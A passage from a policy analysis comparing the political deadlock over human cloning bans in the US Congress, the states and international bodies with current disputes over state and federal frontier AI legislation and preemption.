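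The Center for Public Integrity cites a CNN/Time poll, taken after the Dolly announcement, in which 89% of Americans called human cloning morally unacceptable, but the senators were arguing about research. Biotechnology and drug companies, patients' groups and universities said that the Republican bill would criminalize work on treatments for cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and abortion rights groups feared it would be used to restrict abortion. The National Right to Life Committee urged senators to reject Feinstein's bill because it allowed scientists to create and then destroy cloned embryos.

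The biotechnology lobby had far more money than its opponents. Its main association spent more than $1.6 million on lobbying between July 1997 and December 1998, and the company Genentech spent more than $1 million. Those totals cover all their lobbying, so the share spent on cloning is unknown. Some people on the losing side blamed the defeat on their own side's mistakes. Richard Doerflinger, of the Catholic bishops' conference, called the vote "ill-advised", and an activist who wanted a ban thought the bill was badly drafted.

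It is doubtful that the industry wanted any law. It praised Feinstein's bill without endorsing it, and Joe Pierle, who had helped draft the Republican bill, said industry lobbyists refused to suggest improvements to it. Feinstein's office insisted that she had the votes to pass her bill and blamed the committee's leaders for blocking it.

### What the House passed and what it rejected

The Senate never voted on a cloning ban again. The House voted three times in the next decade.

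| Date | Chamber | Sponsors | What the bill banned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 1998 | Senate | Bond, Frist, Lott | Both kinds of cloning | 42 votes to end debate; 60 needed |
| July 2001 | House | Weldon | Both kinds | Passed, 265 to 162 |
| 2003 | House | Weldon | Both kinds | Passed |
| 6 June 2007 | House | DeGette | Reproductive cloning only | Failed, 204 to 213 |

Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, sponsored a bill to outlaw the creation of any cloned human embryo. The House passed it in 2001 with 62% of the votes cast, a share that would have been enough to end a filibuster in the Senate. Sam Brownback's Senate version never reached the floor, and the Senate also took no action after the House passed Weldon's bill again in 2003. The two men tried again in 2005 and 2007 and made even less progress.

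Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, brought the narrower ban to a surprise House vote in 2007. That morning the White House announced that President Bush would veto any bill that allowed research cloning. In *The House Votes on Cloning*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Fry-Revere (2007) called the deadlock the best result and hoped that Congress and the president would stay "at loggerheads" long enough for the science to advance. She also complained that people could face ten years in prison under a bill that did not define an "attempt" to clone or the "equivalent of a uterus".

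### A model of the deadlock

A simple model shows how two groups that both oppose reproductive cloning can end up with no law against it. The possible outcomes are a ban on both reproductive and research cloning, a ban on reproductive cloning alone, and no law. Suppose the Senate has two factions of at least 41 members each, so either can block a bill.

| Faction | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
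| Opponents of embryo research | Total ban | No law | Partial ban |
| Supporters of research cloning | Partial ban | No law | Total ban |

Supporters of research cloning prefer no law to a total ban, and opponents of embryo research prefer no law to a partial ban, so each faction blocks the other's bill. No law passes, although that is neither faction's first choice. More debate or better drafting would not help, because each faction would still prefer no law to the other's ban.

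The deadlock would end if either faction came to see having no law as the worst outcome. If opponents of embryo research still wanted a total ban most but preferred a partial ban to no law, they would stop blocking the partial ban and it would pass. If supporters of research cloning still wanted a partial ban most but preferred a total ban to no law, the total ban would pass. If both factions changed, both would prefer either ban to no law, but each might still hold out for its own.

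Supporters of research cloning preferred no law to a total ban because a total ban would have ended research they valued. It is less obvious why opponents preferred no law to a partial ban. Research cloning with private money was already legal in most of the country, so a partial ban would have taken nothing away from them and would have stopped one of the two things they opposed. They objected on moral grounds because the partial ban would have legally required that cloned embryos be destroyed or permanently frozen. They also had a tactical reason, though few of them said so. The ban on cloning children was the popular half of their bill, and if Congress enacted it separately, they would have to pass a ban on research cloning on its own merits.

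Each faction's ranking of the options also depends on how likely it thinks a cloned child is. Suppose both factions count the birth of one as a loss of 100 points, opponents of embryo research count voting for a partial ban as a loss of 20, and supporters of research cloning count a total ban as a loss of 30. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes either ban would work perfectly.

| Faction | Total ban | Partial ban | No law, 5% chance of a cloned child | No law, 25% chance |
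|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of embryo research | 0 | −20 | −5 | −25 |
| Supporters of research cloning | −30 | 0 | −5 | −25 |

At 5%, both factions would rather have no law than the other side's ban. At 25%, opponents of embryo research prefer even the partial ban to no law, so the partial ban passes. This fits how quickly Britain passed its partial ban in 2001, after a court ruling had removed the existing protection. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA's claim that it could stop reproductive cloning made passing no law seem safe.

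The model also explains why the same dispute was less of an obstacle to legislation elsewhere. In the British House of Commons, opponents of embryo research could not block the bill after they lost the vote on Edward Leigh's amendment.

### Members who did not fit the model

Many members crossed party lines. Sixty-three Democrats voted for Weldon's total ban in 2001, and 19 Republicans voted against it. Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator, repeatedly introduced bills to ban reproductive cloning and allow research cloning under some restrictions, as James Greenwood did in the House. In 2009 Bart Stupak, a Democrat, sponsored a total ban with 60 Republican cosponsors and only two from his own party.

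Most of these members fit the model well enough if its factions are defined by views on embryos rather than by party. Hatch and Greenwood belonged with the supporters of research cloning, and Stupak with the opponents of embryo research. Members who cross party lines change the size of the factions, but they break the deadlock only if one faction reaches 60 senators.

Some of the 63 Democrats may have opposed embryo research, but others may have preferred a partial ban and voted for a total one because they thought it better than no law. Legislators with that second view can break the deadlock. A single vote between a total ban and no law does not show which Democrats held which view, since both groups would vote yes. Either way, the Senate had too few such Democrats to pass a total ban.

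Some people looked for a compromise that the model leaves out. In 2001 Brian Kerns, an Indiana Republican, proposed banning cloning done with the intent of implanting the resulting embryo. His wording did not forbid research. It also did not require anyone to destroy an embryo, which answered the moral objection to a partial ban, but it offered nothing to members who wanted to stop research cloning.

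A majority of the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised Bush, proposed a four-year moratorium on research cloning. *Cloning: A Policy Analysis* (Javitt, Suthers and Hudson, 2005) records that ten of the seventeen members who took a position opposed research cloning, but seven of those ten wanted only the moratorium. Israel and Russia had put time limits on a ban that hardly anyone opposed. A four-year halt to research would still have burdened scientists and patients, and Congress did not adopt it.

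If Doerflinger was right that the biotechnology industry supported Feinstein's bill only to defeat the Republican one, the industry belonged to neither faction. It would have preferred no law to a partial ban, and a partial ban to a total ban. Its lobbyists could then have gotten their first choice by keeping the two factions from agreeing on a bill, without persuading anybody that cloning was acceptable.

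Javitt and her colleagues also collected the positions of American organizations in March 2005. Nearly all opposed reproductive cloning, and the exceptions included the Libertarian Party and Clonaid, the Raelians' company. The organizations disagreed about research cloning, and not simply along religious or political lines. The American Medical Association and the main association of Orthodox synagogues supported it. The Catholic bishops, the Southern Baptists, the feminist health group Our Bodies Ourselves and the California Nurses Association opposed it.

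The same researchers had surveyed 4,834 Americans in 2004. A large majority disapproved of cloning to have a child, and a smaller majority disapproved of creating cloned embryos for research. But these opinions were not firmly held and seemed to follow people's views on abortion and medical research, and many respondents were wrong about what scientists could already do. Most voters wanted some ban but had no settled view of which one, so members of Congress could reject the other side's bill at little electoral risk.

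### Seventeen state laws

Each state could set its own law on human cloning, and by 2015 seventeen had passed one. The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* sorts these laws by what they prohibit.

| Type of law | States, with the year of the first ban where known |
|---|---|
| Ban on both kinds of cloning (7) | Michigan 1998, Arkansas 2003, North Dakota 2003, Oklahoma 2009, Arizona 2010, South Dakota, Virginia |
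| Ban on reproductive cloning only (10) | California 1997, Rhode Island 1998, New Jersey 2004, Connecticut 2005, Massachusetts 2005, Maryland 2006, Missouri 2006, Iowa 2007, Illinois 2008, Montana 2009 |

California acted within the year, but the states as a group were slower than the countries in Pattinson and Caulfield's survey. Javitt and her colleagues counted twelve states with laws explicitly about cloning in April 2005, eight years after Dolly. That is 24% of states, compared with a corrected figure of 64% for the 22 countries at the same point. Many more states had considered legislation, with 50 bills pending in 25 state legislatures by April 1998. The drug and biotechnology industries lobbied against these bills as well and encouraged the states to send resolutions to Congress instead. The federal debate may also have helped the industries, because a state legislator could reasonably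 expect a national law.

The states that did legislate avoided the deadlock because one faction was usually strong enough to win. Most state senates have no equivalent of the filibuster, and a state where opponents of embryo research hold a clear majority can pass a total ban without support from other states. In Minnesota, each side could block the other. The legislature passed a total ban in 2011, but Governor Mark Dayton vetoed it, so the state's only cloning law was a 1973 statute on experiments with human embryos and fetuses, which may or may not cover clones. Supporters of research could also bypass a legislature through a ballot measure. In 2004, California voters approved one that protected research cloning in the state constitution and set aside $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years.

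The state laws varied in what they prohibited. Arizona prohibits making a human embryo in the laboratory by any means except joining egg and sperm, which covers techniques not yet invented. Connecticut defines cloning as causing a person's copied genes to develop past gastrulation, the stage about two weeks in when the embryo forms its first layers of tissue, so it prohibits creating a cloned child but not research on younger embryos. Indiana has no general ban but revokes the licence of a hospital that allows cloning, which may not affect private laboratories.

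Some states also set expiry dates. California's first ban was due to expire on 1 January 2003, and the legislature replaced it in 2002. Louisiana's 1999 ban expired in 2003 because the legislature did not renew it. Rhode Island passed three successive laws, one of which expired in 2010. Oregon, where scientists first derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, has never had a cloning law.

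*Demographic profile of states with human cloning laws* (2007) applies the approach of Stabile's national study to the states. States with a cloning law were more likely to allow research cloning if they had a larger biotechnology sector, more permissive abortion laws, fewer Evangelical Protestants and a more liberal electorate. Stabile had expected large Catholic populations to be associated with restrictive laws, but found a strong association with permissive ones.

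The Catholic result probably reflects which states have many Catholics. Massachusetts, Rhode Island, Connecticut and New Jersey are among the most Catholic states, and they are also liberal and have many biotechnology firms or universities. With so few laws to compare, a statistical model can hardly separate these influences. The study also leaves out the 33 states without a law, so it can help explain which faction won in the states that legislated, but not why the others did nothing. Still, the finding that both moral views and economic interests mattered fits the lobbying in Washington, where churches and drug companies opposed each other.

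### State laws on frontier AI

California was first again with a broad bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they could have faced lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost regardless of how people used them.

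Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law. It requires developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to release information about a model's abilities and safety tests when they launch it. They must also report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with nearly the same transparency rules, and Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that adds audits by outside firms.

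Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives examples of how little state AI laws can demand. xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. In Illinois, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete to be lenient. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, does not blame the drafters, because he thinks no state has the staff or expertise to run a technical audit system for companies based elsewhere.

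California's two AI bills can be put into the cloning model, with SB 1047 as the strict law and SB 53 as the mild one. Newsom preferred the mild law to no law, and no law to the strict one. SB 1047's supporters most wanted the strict law but accepted the mild one over nothing, so a law passed. Opponents of embryo research in Congress never made that concession. The difference is partly one of principle, because a law requiring companies to publish safety documents does not commit its supporters to anything they find wrong. They can also ask for more the next year. Bullock says these state laws were always intended as a foundation for later efforts.

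The states also copied one another on AI, whereas they had split into two camps on cloning. A company can use one safety framework in all three states, but research cloning that is legal in California is an offence in Michigan.

### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The drug makers' association argued for it in 1998, telling BioWorld that any cloning law should be federal and uniform across all 50 states. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a similar case for AI in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They acknowledged serious work by the states but argued that the risks cross state lines.

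| Date | Attempt to replace or limit state AI laws |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate removes a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, by 99 votes to 1 |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| Early June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan publish a draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years |
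| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws |
| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, goes to committee |
| September 2026 | Senate talks on a bill with federal safety duties and preemption stall |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan proposes letting stricter state laws stand |

The 2025 moratorium would have blocked most state laws written specifically for AI and put almost nothing in their place. Opposition was weaker than the 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium suggests, because its supporters had already given up on a compromise. Trump's order then tried to achieve part of the same aim without Congress, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president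 nor the Federal Trade Commission has the power to preempt state law.

The executive's efforts may still have had an effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a milder one based on notices to the public, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. The FDA's untested claim of authority over cloning had similarly driven Brigitte Boisselier's project abroad.

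The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 was the first serious compromise between the two sides. Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, accepted federal duties on transparency, incident reports and audits, and Trahan, who had wanted stronger oversight, accepted preemption. Bullock thought the draft's federal rules were the best yet proposed but judged that it would do more harm than good, because it preempted any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

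The risk comes from how courts read such phrases. California once banned the sale of meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely. The Supreme Court struck the ban down because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do. By the same reasoning, a state rule on using AI could fail if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Bullock expected the draft to displace a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps many state laws that protect children from chatbots. It would also have blocked whatever laws the states might have wanted to pass in the next three years. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, however, the draft would leave the state laws on frontier models in force.

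The FRONTIER Act would limit state law in only three areas. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. State laws on the use of AI, on children, and on matters that apply to every industry would survive, and state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

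In return, the bill would create a federal system with more force than the state laws. It uses the same compute threshold as the California and New York laws. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough, and that body would have 72 hours to refer an imminent danger to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and the company could appeal to a federal court. One weakness is that the official in charge could raise the threshold but apparently not lower it to cover strong models trained with less computing power. States would have little room to fill that gap, since they could impose no new duties in the three areas.

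In separate Senate negotiations, majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a duty on developers to prevent catastrophic risks, a government power to block unsafe models, and preemption. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the senators disagreed over who would run the safety tests. By the end of September it was unclear whether they could introduce a bill before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

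Congress can act on AI when a bill has little opposition. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) follows a selection of federal AI bills and in August listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

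### Does the AI dispute have the same structure?

Most members on both sides want some federal protection against catastrophic AI risks, just as most of Congress wanted to stop reproductive cloning, but they disagree about what should come with it. The table ranks five options from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for each side. The rankings are inferred from what the two sides have proposed and rejected, and individual members will differ.

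| Option | Those who want one national rule | Those who want to keep state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption with no federal duties (2025 moratorium) | 1 | 5 |
| Federal duties with broad preemption (June 2026 draft) | 2 | 4 |
| Federal duties with narrow preemption (FRONTIER Act) | 3 | 2 |
| No federal law | 4 | 3 |
| Federal duties, with stricter state laws left in force | 5 | 1 |

The narrow exchange in the middle row is the only option that both sides prefer to having no law. Each side also likes proposals that the other considers worse than no law. Without the middle row, the table would describe the deadlock over cloning, where Congress had no option that both sides preferred to doing nothing. AI law is easier to divide, since a bill can preempt some subjects and not others, whereas every cloning bill had to either allow or forbid research cloning.

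Bullock's position depends on the scope of preemption. He would rather have no law than the June draft, but he calls it "a very reasonable compromise" to replace only the state laws on catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same subjects. He predicted that such an exchange would win over most AI safety groups, or at least end their opposition. After the July revision, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, said the narrower preemption and the audit rules had eased earlier concerns, according to Capitol Releases.

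Others still object. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the preemption clause and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. A group that expects the states to soon pass much stronger laws has good reason to prefer no federal law to even the narrow exchange. If enough senators reason the same way, the deadlock will return.

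The biotechnology industry could continue its research without a federal cloning law, but without a federal AI law, developers face new state laws each year and a government that can withdraw their products by letter, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency procedure. AI companies may therefore want a federal statute for protection, which no biotechnology company needed in 1998. This should make agreement easier, though the companies will prefer the least demanding version.

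The comparison is limited because preemption is not the only obstacle. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators disagreed about how far federal safety rules should go, and they would have disagreed about this even if no state had passed an AI law. The president can also block a bill, and in September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. At the time, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, senators from different parties, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, but neither leads his party.

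After the November elections, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect Democrats to take control of both chambers in January 2027. Trahan's latest version would treat the federal rules as a minimum, like the federal minimum wage, and let stricter state laws stand. Those who want to keep state laws prefer this approach to any other, while those who want one national rule probably like it least and will still have the filibuster and Trump's veto. The FRONTIER Act lapses with the old Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it and decide which version of preemption to include.

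## International declarations and treaties

Within three months of the Dolly announcement, governments jointly condemned the cloning of people, but in a text with no legal force. A worldwide treaty later failed at the United Nations because governments disagreed about research cloning, the same disagreement that kept Congress from banning reproductive cloning. The only binding treaty devoted to cloning is European, and about half the members of the organization that drafted it have ratified it.

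| Text | Date | Time after Dolly | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) resolution | 14 May 1997 | 81 days | None |
| Group of Eight statement | June 1997 | 4 months | None |
| UNESCO declaration on the human genome | 11 November 1997 | 262 days | None |
| Council of Europe protocol, opened for signature | 12 January 1998 | 324 days | None until enough states ratified it |
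| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | 7 December 2000 | 3.8 years | Binding since December 2009, but only where EU law applies |
| Council of Europe protocol, in force | 1 March 2001 | 4.0 years | Binds the states that ratify it |
| UN Declaration on Human Cloning | 8 March 2005 | 8.0 years | None |

### Quick statements

In May 1997 WHO member states resolved that using cloning to replicate people was ethically unacceptable. Peru's law followed eight weeks later and was the first clear ban after Dolly in Pattinson and Caulfield's survey. In June the leaders of the Group of Eight agreed on "the need for appropriate domestic measures" to stop anyone using nuclear transfer to create a child, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In November UNESCO's members adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, which names reproductive cloning as a practice that states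 should not permit.

These dates depended a good deal on when each body was due to meet. The WHO's assembly meets every May and the Group of Eight held a summit every summer, so both had a meeting coming up when the news broke. UNESCO's General Conference meets only every second autumn. If the Roslin team had made its announcement in December 1997, UNESCO's members could not have adopted a declaration until 1999. UNESCO had also been working on a genome declaration since 1993, so it only had to add a sentence on cloning to an existing draft. Switzerland's parliament was quick for much the same reason.

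The Group of Eight statement is the easiest to check against what governments did next, because its signatories promised domestic measures. Germany already had a ban and Britain believed it had one. Of the other six, Japan legislated in 2000, Russia in 2002, and Italy, Canada and France in 2004, while the United States never did. The median time for the six was about seven years, no shorter than the median for the whole survey. The signatories still had to get bills through their legislatures, and in the United States presidential support was not enough to do that.

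### The Council of Europe's protocol

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization, separate from the EU, that now has 46 members. It could act within a year because it already had a treaty to build on. After years of negotiation, its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine opened for signature on 4 April 1997, 41 days after the Dolly announcement. The drafters then added a short supplement on cloning.

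Article 1 of the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human ...". It defines "genetically identical" as having the same nuclear genes, so a defendant could not argue that the DNA a clone gets from the egg makes it genetically different, a defence that might work under the German law. The preamble says that cloning people "may become a technical possibility", an unusually frank acknowledgement that the drafters were acting on a forecast.

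Nineteen states signed the protocol on the first day. It needed five ratifications, at least four from members of the Council, and would take effect three to four months after the fifth. Slovakia, Slovenia and Greece ratified in 1998 and Spain in January 2000. Georgia was fifth, in November 2000, and the protocol took effect on 1 March 2001.

Ratifications then came slowly. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, counted 23 of the 47 member states at the time. Türkiye became the twenty-fourth in November 2017, almost twenty years after it signed, and the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) shows none since. Russia left the organization in 2022, so 24 of the 46 current members (52%) have ratified.

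Countries in the other 48% do not necessarily allow cloning. Nine states signed the protocol but never ratified it, including Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, which have all banned reproductive cloning in their own law. Denmark and France ratified the parent convention but not the protocol. Ratifying changes little at home for a country that already has a national ban, and it takes up parliamentary time.

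Germany, Britain, Belgium, Austria and Ireland cannot sign the protocol because they have not signed its parent convention. When the protocol opened, a British health department spokeswoman told Laurance, the health editor of *The Independent*, that its principles were "already reflected in UK law". Ministers repeated the point in a written parliamentary answer in April 1999, and added that it would be wrong to sign the convention while they were still consulting on it. In November 2001 the High Court held that British law did not cover cloned embryos. Ratifying the protocol would not have closed that gap by itself, since British courts do not enforce a treaty until Parliament has written it into statute. But it would have given government lawyers a reason to check the 1990 Act against the treaty.

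### What counts as a human being

Accounts of the protocol differ on whether it covers research cloning. Laurance reported that it allows scientists to clone cells for research, while the Center for Public Integrity lists it as a ban on both reproductive and research cloning. Either reading is possible because the protocol does not define "human being". When the Netherlands signed in May 1998, it declared that it understood the term to mean only someone who has been born. A government that regards an embryo as a human being can read the protocol as a ban on research cloning.

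The vague wording let governments with incompatible views sign the same text. Timing probably helped too, because the protocol opened ten months before the first human embryonic stem cells gave research cloning a clear medical purpose, and few people yet had reason to defend it. The Dutch declaration shows that at least one government had considered the question, but few thought it worth contesting then, although it had become the main issue by 2001.

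### The treaty that failed at the United Nations

In January 2001 Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos announced that they planned to clone a human. That summer France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning. They wanted to secure the ban everyone agreed on and leave research cloning for later. In December the Assembly set up a committee, open to all member states, to work on the treaty.

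A group of states led at different times by the United States, Spain and Costa Rica rejected that order of work. As Langlois explains, they feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would imply approval of cloning for research. States that wanted to allow the research could not accept a ban on both. By October 2003 the Assembly's legal committee had two rival drafts. Costa Rica's draft, backed by the United States and 43 other countries, called for a treaty against all cloning. Belgium's, with 13 other sponsors, would have banned reproductive cloning and left each state to decide about cloning for research.

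The committee voted on neither. On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the subject for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Supporters of research cloning generally voted for the delay, which they preferred to a mandate to negotiate a total ban. In December the full Assembly shortened the delay to one year.

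A year later the two sides still disagreed, and in November 2004 they gave up on a treaty and agreed to work on a declaration instead. The Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so 44% of the UN's 191 members voted in favour. Largely Catholic countries and the United States supported it, many Islamic states abstained, and Britain and other countries with embryo research programmes opposed it. France and Germany had started the process together, but France voted against the declaration and Germany voted for it.

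The declaration asks states to outlaw all types of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which would condemn all cloning, or "to the extent that", which would let a government decide that research cloning is compatible with human dignity and continue to allow it. Bernard Siegel, an American lawyer who lobbied for research cloning, said the other side was using a confusing text to disguise its failure to get a treaty.

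Unlike the Senate, the UN General Assembly has no filibuster, but a minority of states could still block a ban. If one delegation had switched sides in November 2003, the motion to delay would have failed and the Costa Rican draft might well have passed, but that would only have started negotiations. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and Britain, China, South Korea and Belgium were not going to ratify a ban on research they permitted. The countries whose laboratories mattered most could therefore block a ban on their own research however the Assembly voted.

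The members of Belgium's group could have signed a treaty among themselves, as the Council of Europe's members had done, but most of them already prohibited reproductive cloning or were about to. A UN treaty was meant to reach the countries with no law, where someone like Zavos might set up a clinic, but many of those countries opposed the group's proposal.

### UNESCO's second attempt

UNESCO took up human cloning again in 2008, after a research institute of the United Nations University published a report on whether reproductive cloning was inevitable. UNESCO could not easily offer another declaration, because the UN had just adopted one, so its director-general, Koïchiro Matsuura, asked for advice on a binding convention. The International Bioethics Committee, made up of 36 independent experts, gives such advice, and the Intergovernmental Bioethics Committee, made up of 36 states, reviews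 it for UNESCO. Langlois attended several of the meetings, and most of what follows comes from her account.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2008 | The experts' working group recommends a convention against reproductive cloning |
| October 2008 | Many participants doubt that national positions have changed since 2005 |
| June 2009 | The working group calls a convention premature and recommends more dialogue |
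| October 2010 | An enlarged working group again recommends a convention or a moratorium |
| June 2011 | The experts decline to adopt the group's final statement |
| September 2011 | The states note the lack of consensus and ask UNESCO to follow developments |
| July 2015 | The states welcome a new expert report calling for a ban |
| October 2015 | The final report puts a binding ban on reproductive cloning first among its recommendations |
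| 2016–2017 | The experts' work programme does not mention cloning |

The October 2010 meeting was the most awkward. The American delegates could not understand why a convention was "back on the table" when the experts had dropped it the year before. Germany and Brazil also wanted to leave things as they were. One of the experts asked why they thought a convention premature when they had considered it timely in 2001. Some developing countries did want a convention, though not necessarily one that banned cloning.

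By June 2011 the experts were divided as well. Some no longer found the arguments against reproductive cloning strong enough, particularly the argument that a clone would suffer from knowing the life of the person they were copied from. Others saw no point in going on while governments disagreed. Some members wanted a vote on the final statement, but the chair refused because the committee had always worked by consensus. That September he told the states that consensus on a ban would always be impossible because the real issue was the status of the early embryo.

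### Was the procedure to blame?

Langlois thinks the procedure may have been a large part of UNESCO's difficulty in agreeing on a cloning treaty. Requiring consensus gave every expert a veto. The public session on cloning in 2011 lasted little more than an hour, and in 2013 one delegate complained that papers arrived too late for delegates to consult their ministries at home. UNESCO was also pursuing a formal treaty while governments, including Germany's, were moving towards voluntary agreements.

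She proposes a looser form of consensus, borrowed from industrial standards bodies, in which members must consider every objection but need not satisfy it. She would also replace some of the short formal sessions with scenario exercises, pledges by individual states, and workshops where countries share their laws. Her models are the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which is built on national pledges, and the UN's principles on business and human rights. After the UN had twice failed to write rules for companies, a new team visited firms and communities, ran trial complaint procedures, and won the Human Rights Council's endorsement of the principles in 2011.

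The events of 2015 are the best test of Langlois's explanation, but they count against the chair's view more clearly than they support hers. The states agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned, so agreement was possible. Langlois notes that UNESCO had lengthened its discussions in 2014, which may have helped. But the United States had also left the committee of states by then, and scientists had made stem cells from cloned human embryos for the first time in 2013, so it is hard to say which change mattered. A bigger problem for her explanation is that nothing followed from the agreement. Better meetings might produce a recommendation, but no government then wanted a treaty enough to spend years negotiating one.

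A vote in 2011 would probably not have changed much either, since the General Assembly voted in 2003 and 2005 and produced no treaty.

The analogies with climate and business are also loose. A government can be judged on a pledge to cut its emissions by a set amount, and a mining company can test a complaints office. Nobody was cloning children, so there was no conduct to reduce and nothing to test, and Langlois concedes that the debate on cloning has to be largely conceptual. States could pledge at most to pass a law, and many already had.

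Her idea of sharing laws is more promising, because it would help with the lack of legislation in poorer countries, which the working groups kept raising. There is a little evidence that it works. Slovakia's legislators copied the wording of the Council of Europe's protocol into their own health law, and Israel took its time limit from an American proposal that Congress never passed. In both cases a foreign text saved the drafters work. UNESCO could collect and circulate such texts without a treaty, and its committee of states asked the secretariat to do so in 2015.

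### The first AI treaty

The Council of Europe also produced the first binding international treaty on AI, a framework convention on AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was already working on the treaty in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT led heads of government to take up AI. The Council adopted the text on 17 May 2024 (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024) and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September.

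Albania became the twenty-first signatory on 15 June 2026, a little over 21 months after the treaty opened for signature (Council of Europe, 2026). The table compares the two treaties that long after each opened. The dates for the AI treaty come from its entry in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

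| | Cloning protocol | AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 12 January 1998 | 5 September 2024 |
| Signatories on the first day | 19 | 10 |
| Signatories after about 21 months | 28 | 21 |
| Ratifications after about 21 months | 3 | 1 |
| Fifth ratification | After 2 years and 10 months | Not reached |

Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. To match the cloning protocol's pace, they would have to do so by mid-July 2027. No individual EU country has signed, so the ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland,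 Ukraine or Britain.

The AI convention has one advantage over the cloning protocol, which only European countries have signed. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have signed the convention. The United States signed in the last months of the Biden administration, and nothing in President Trump's policy suggests that he will ratify it.

The AI convention is also much weaker than the cloning protocol, which bans human cloning. It calls for governments to make their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts national security and does not limit how capable a model may be. It also lets each state choose how to deal with private companies, so it reaches the companies that build frontier AI only as far as each government wants. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose to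 take "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the obligations through its own AI Act, so ratification changes little there.

### The United Nations on AI

Unlike the cloning declaration, broad texts on AI have passed the General Assembly without a vote. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in August 2025 it created two bodies. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts assess the evidence but may not prescribe policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of meetings for governments and others, planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. This is close to the format Langlois recommends, which starts with shared knowledge and keeps a treaty off the agenda. Neither body has powers over companies or states, which helps explain why nobody insisted on a vote.

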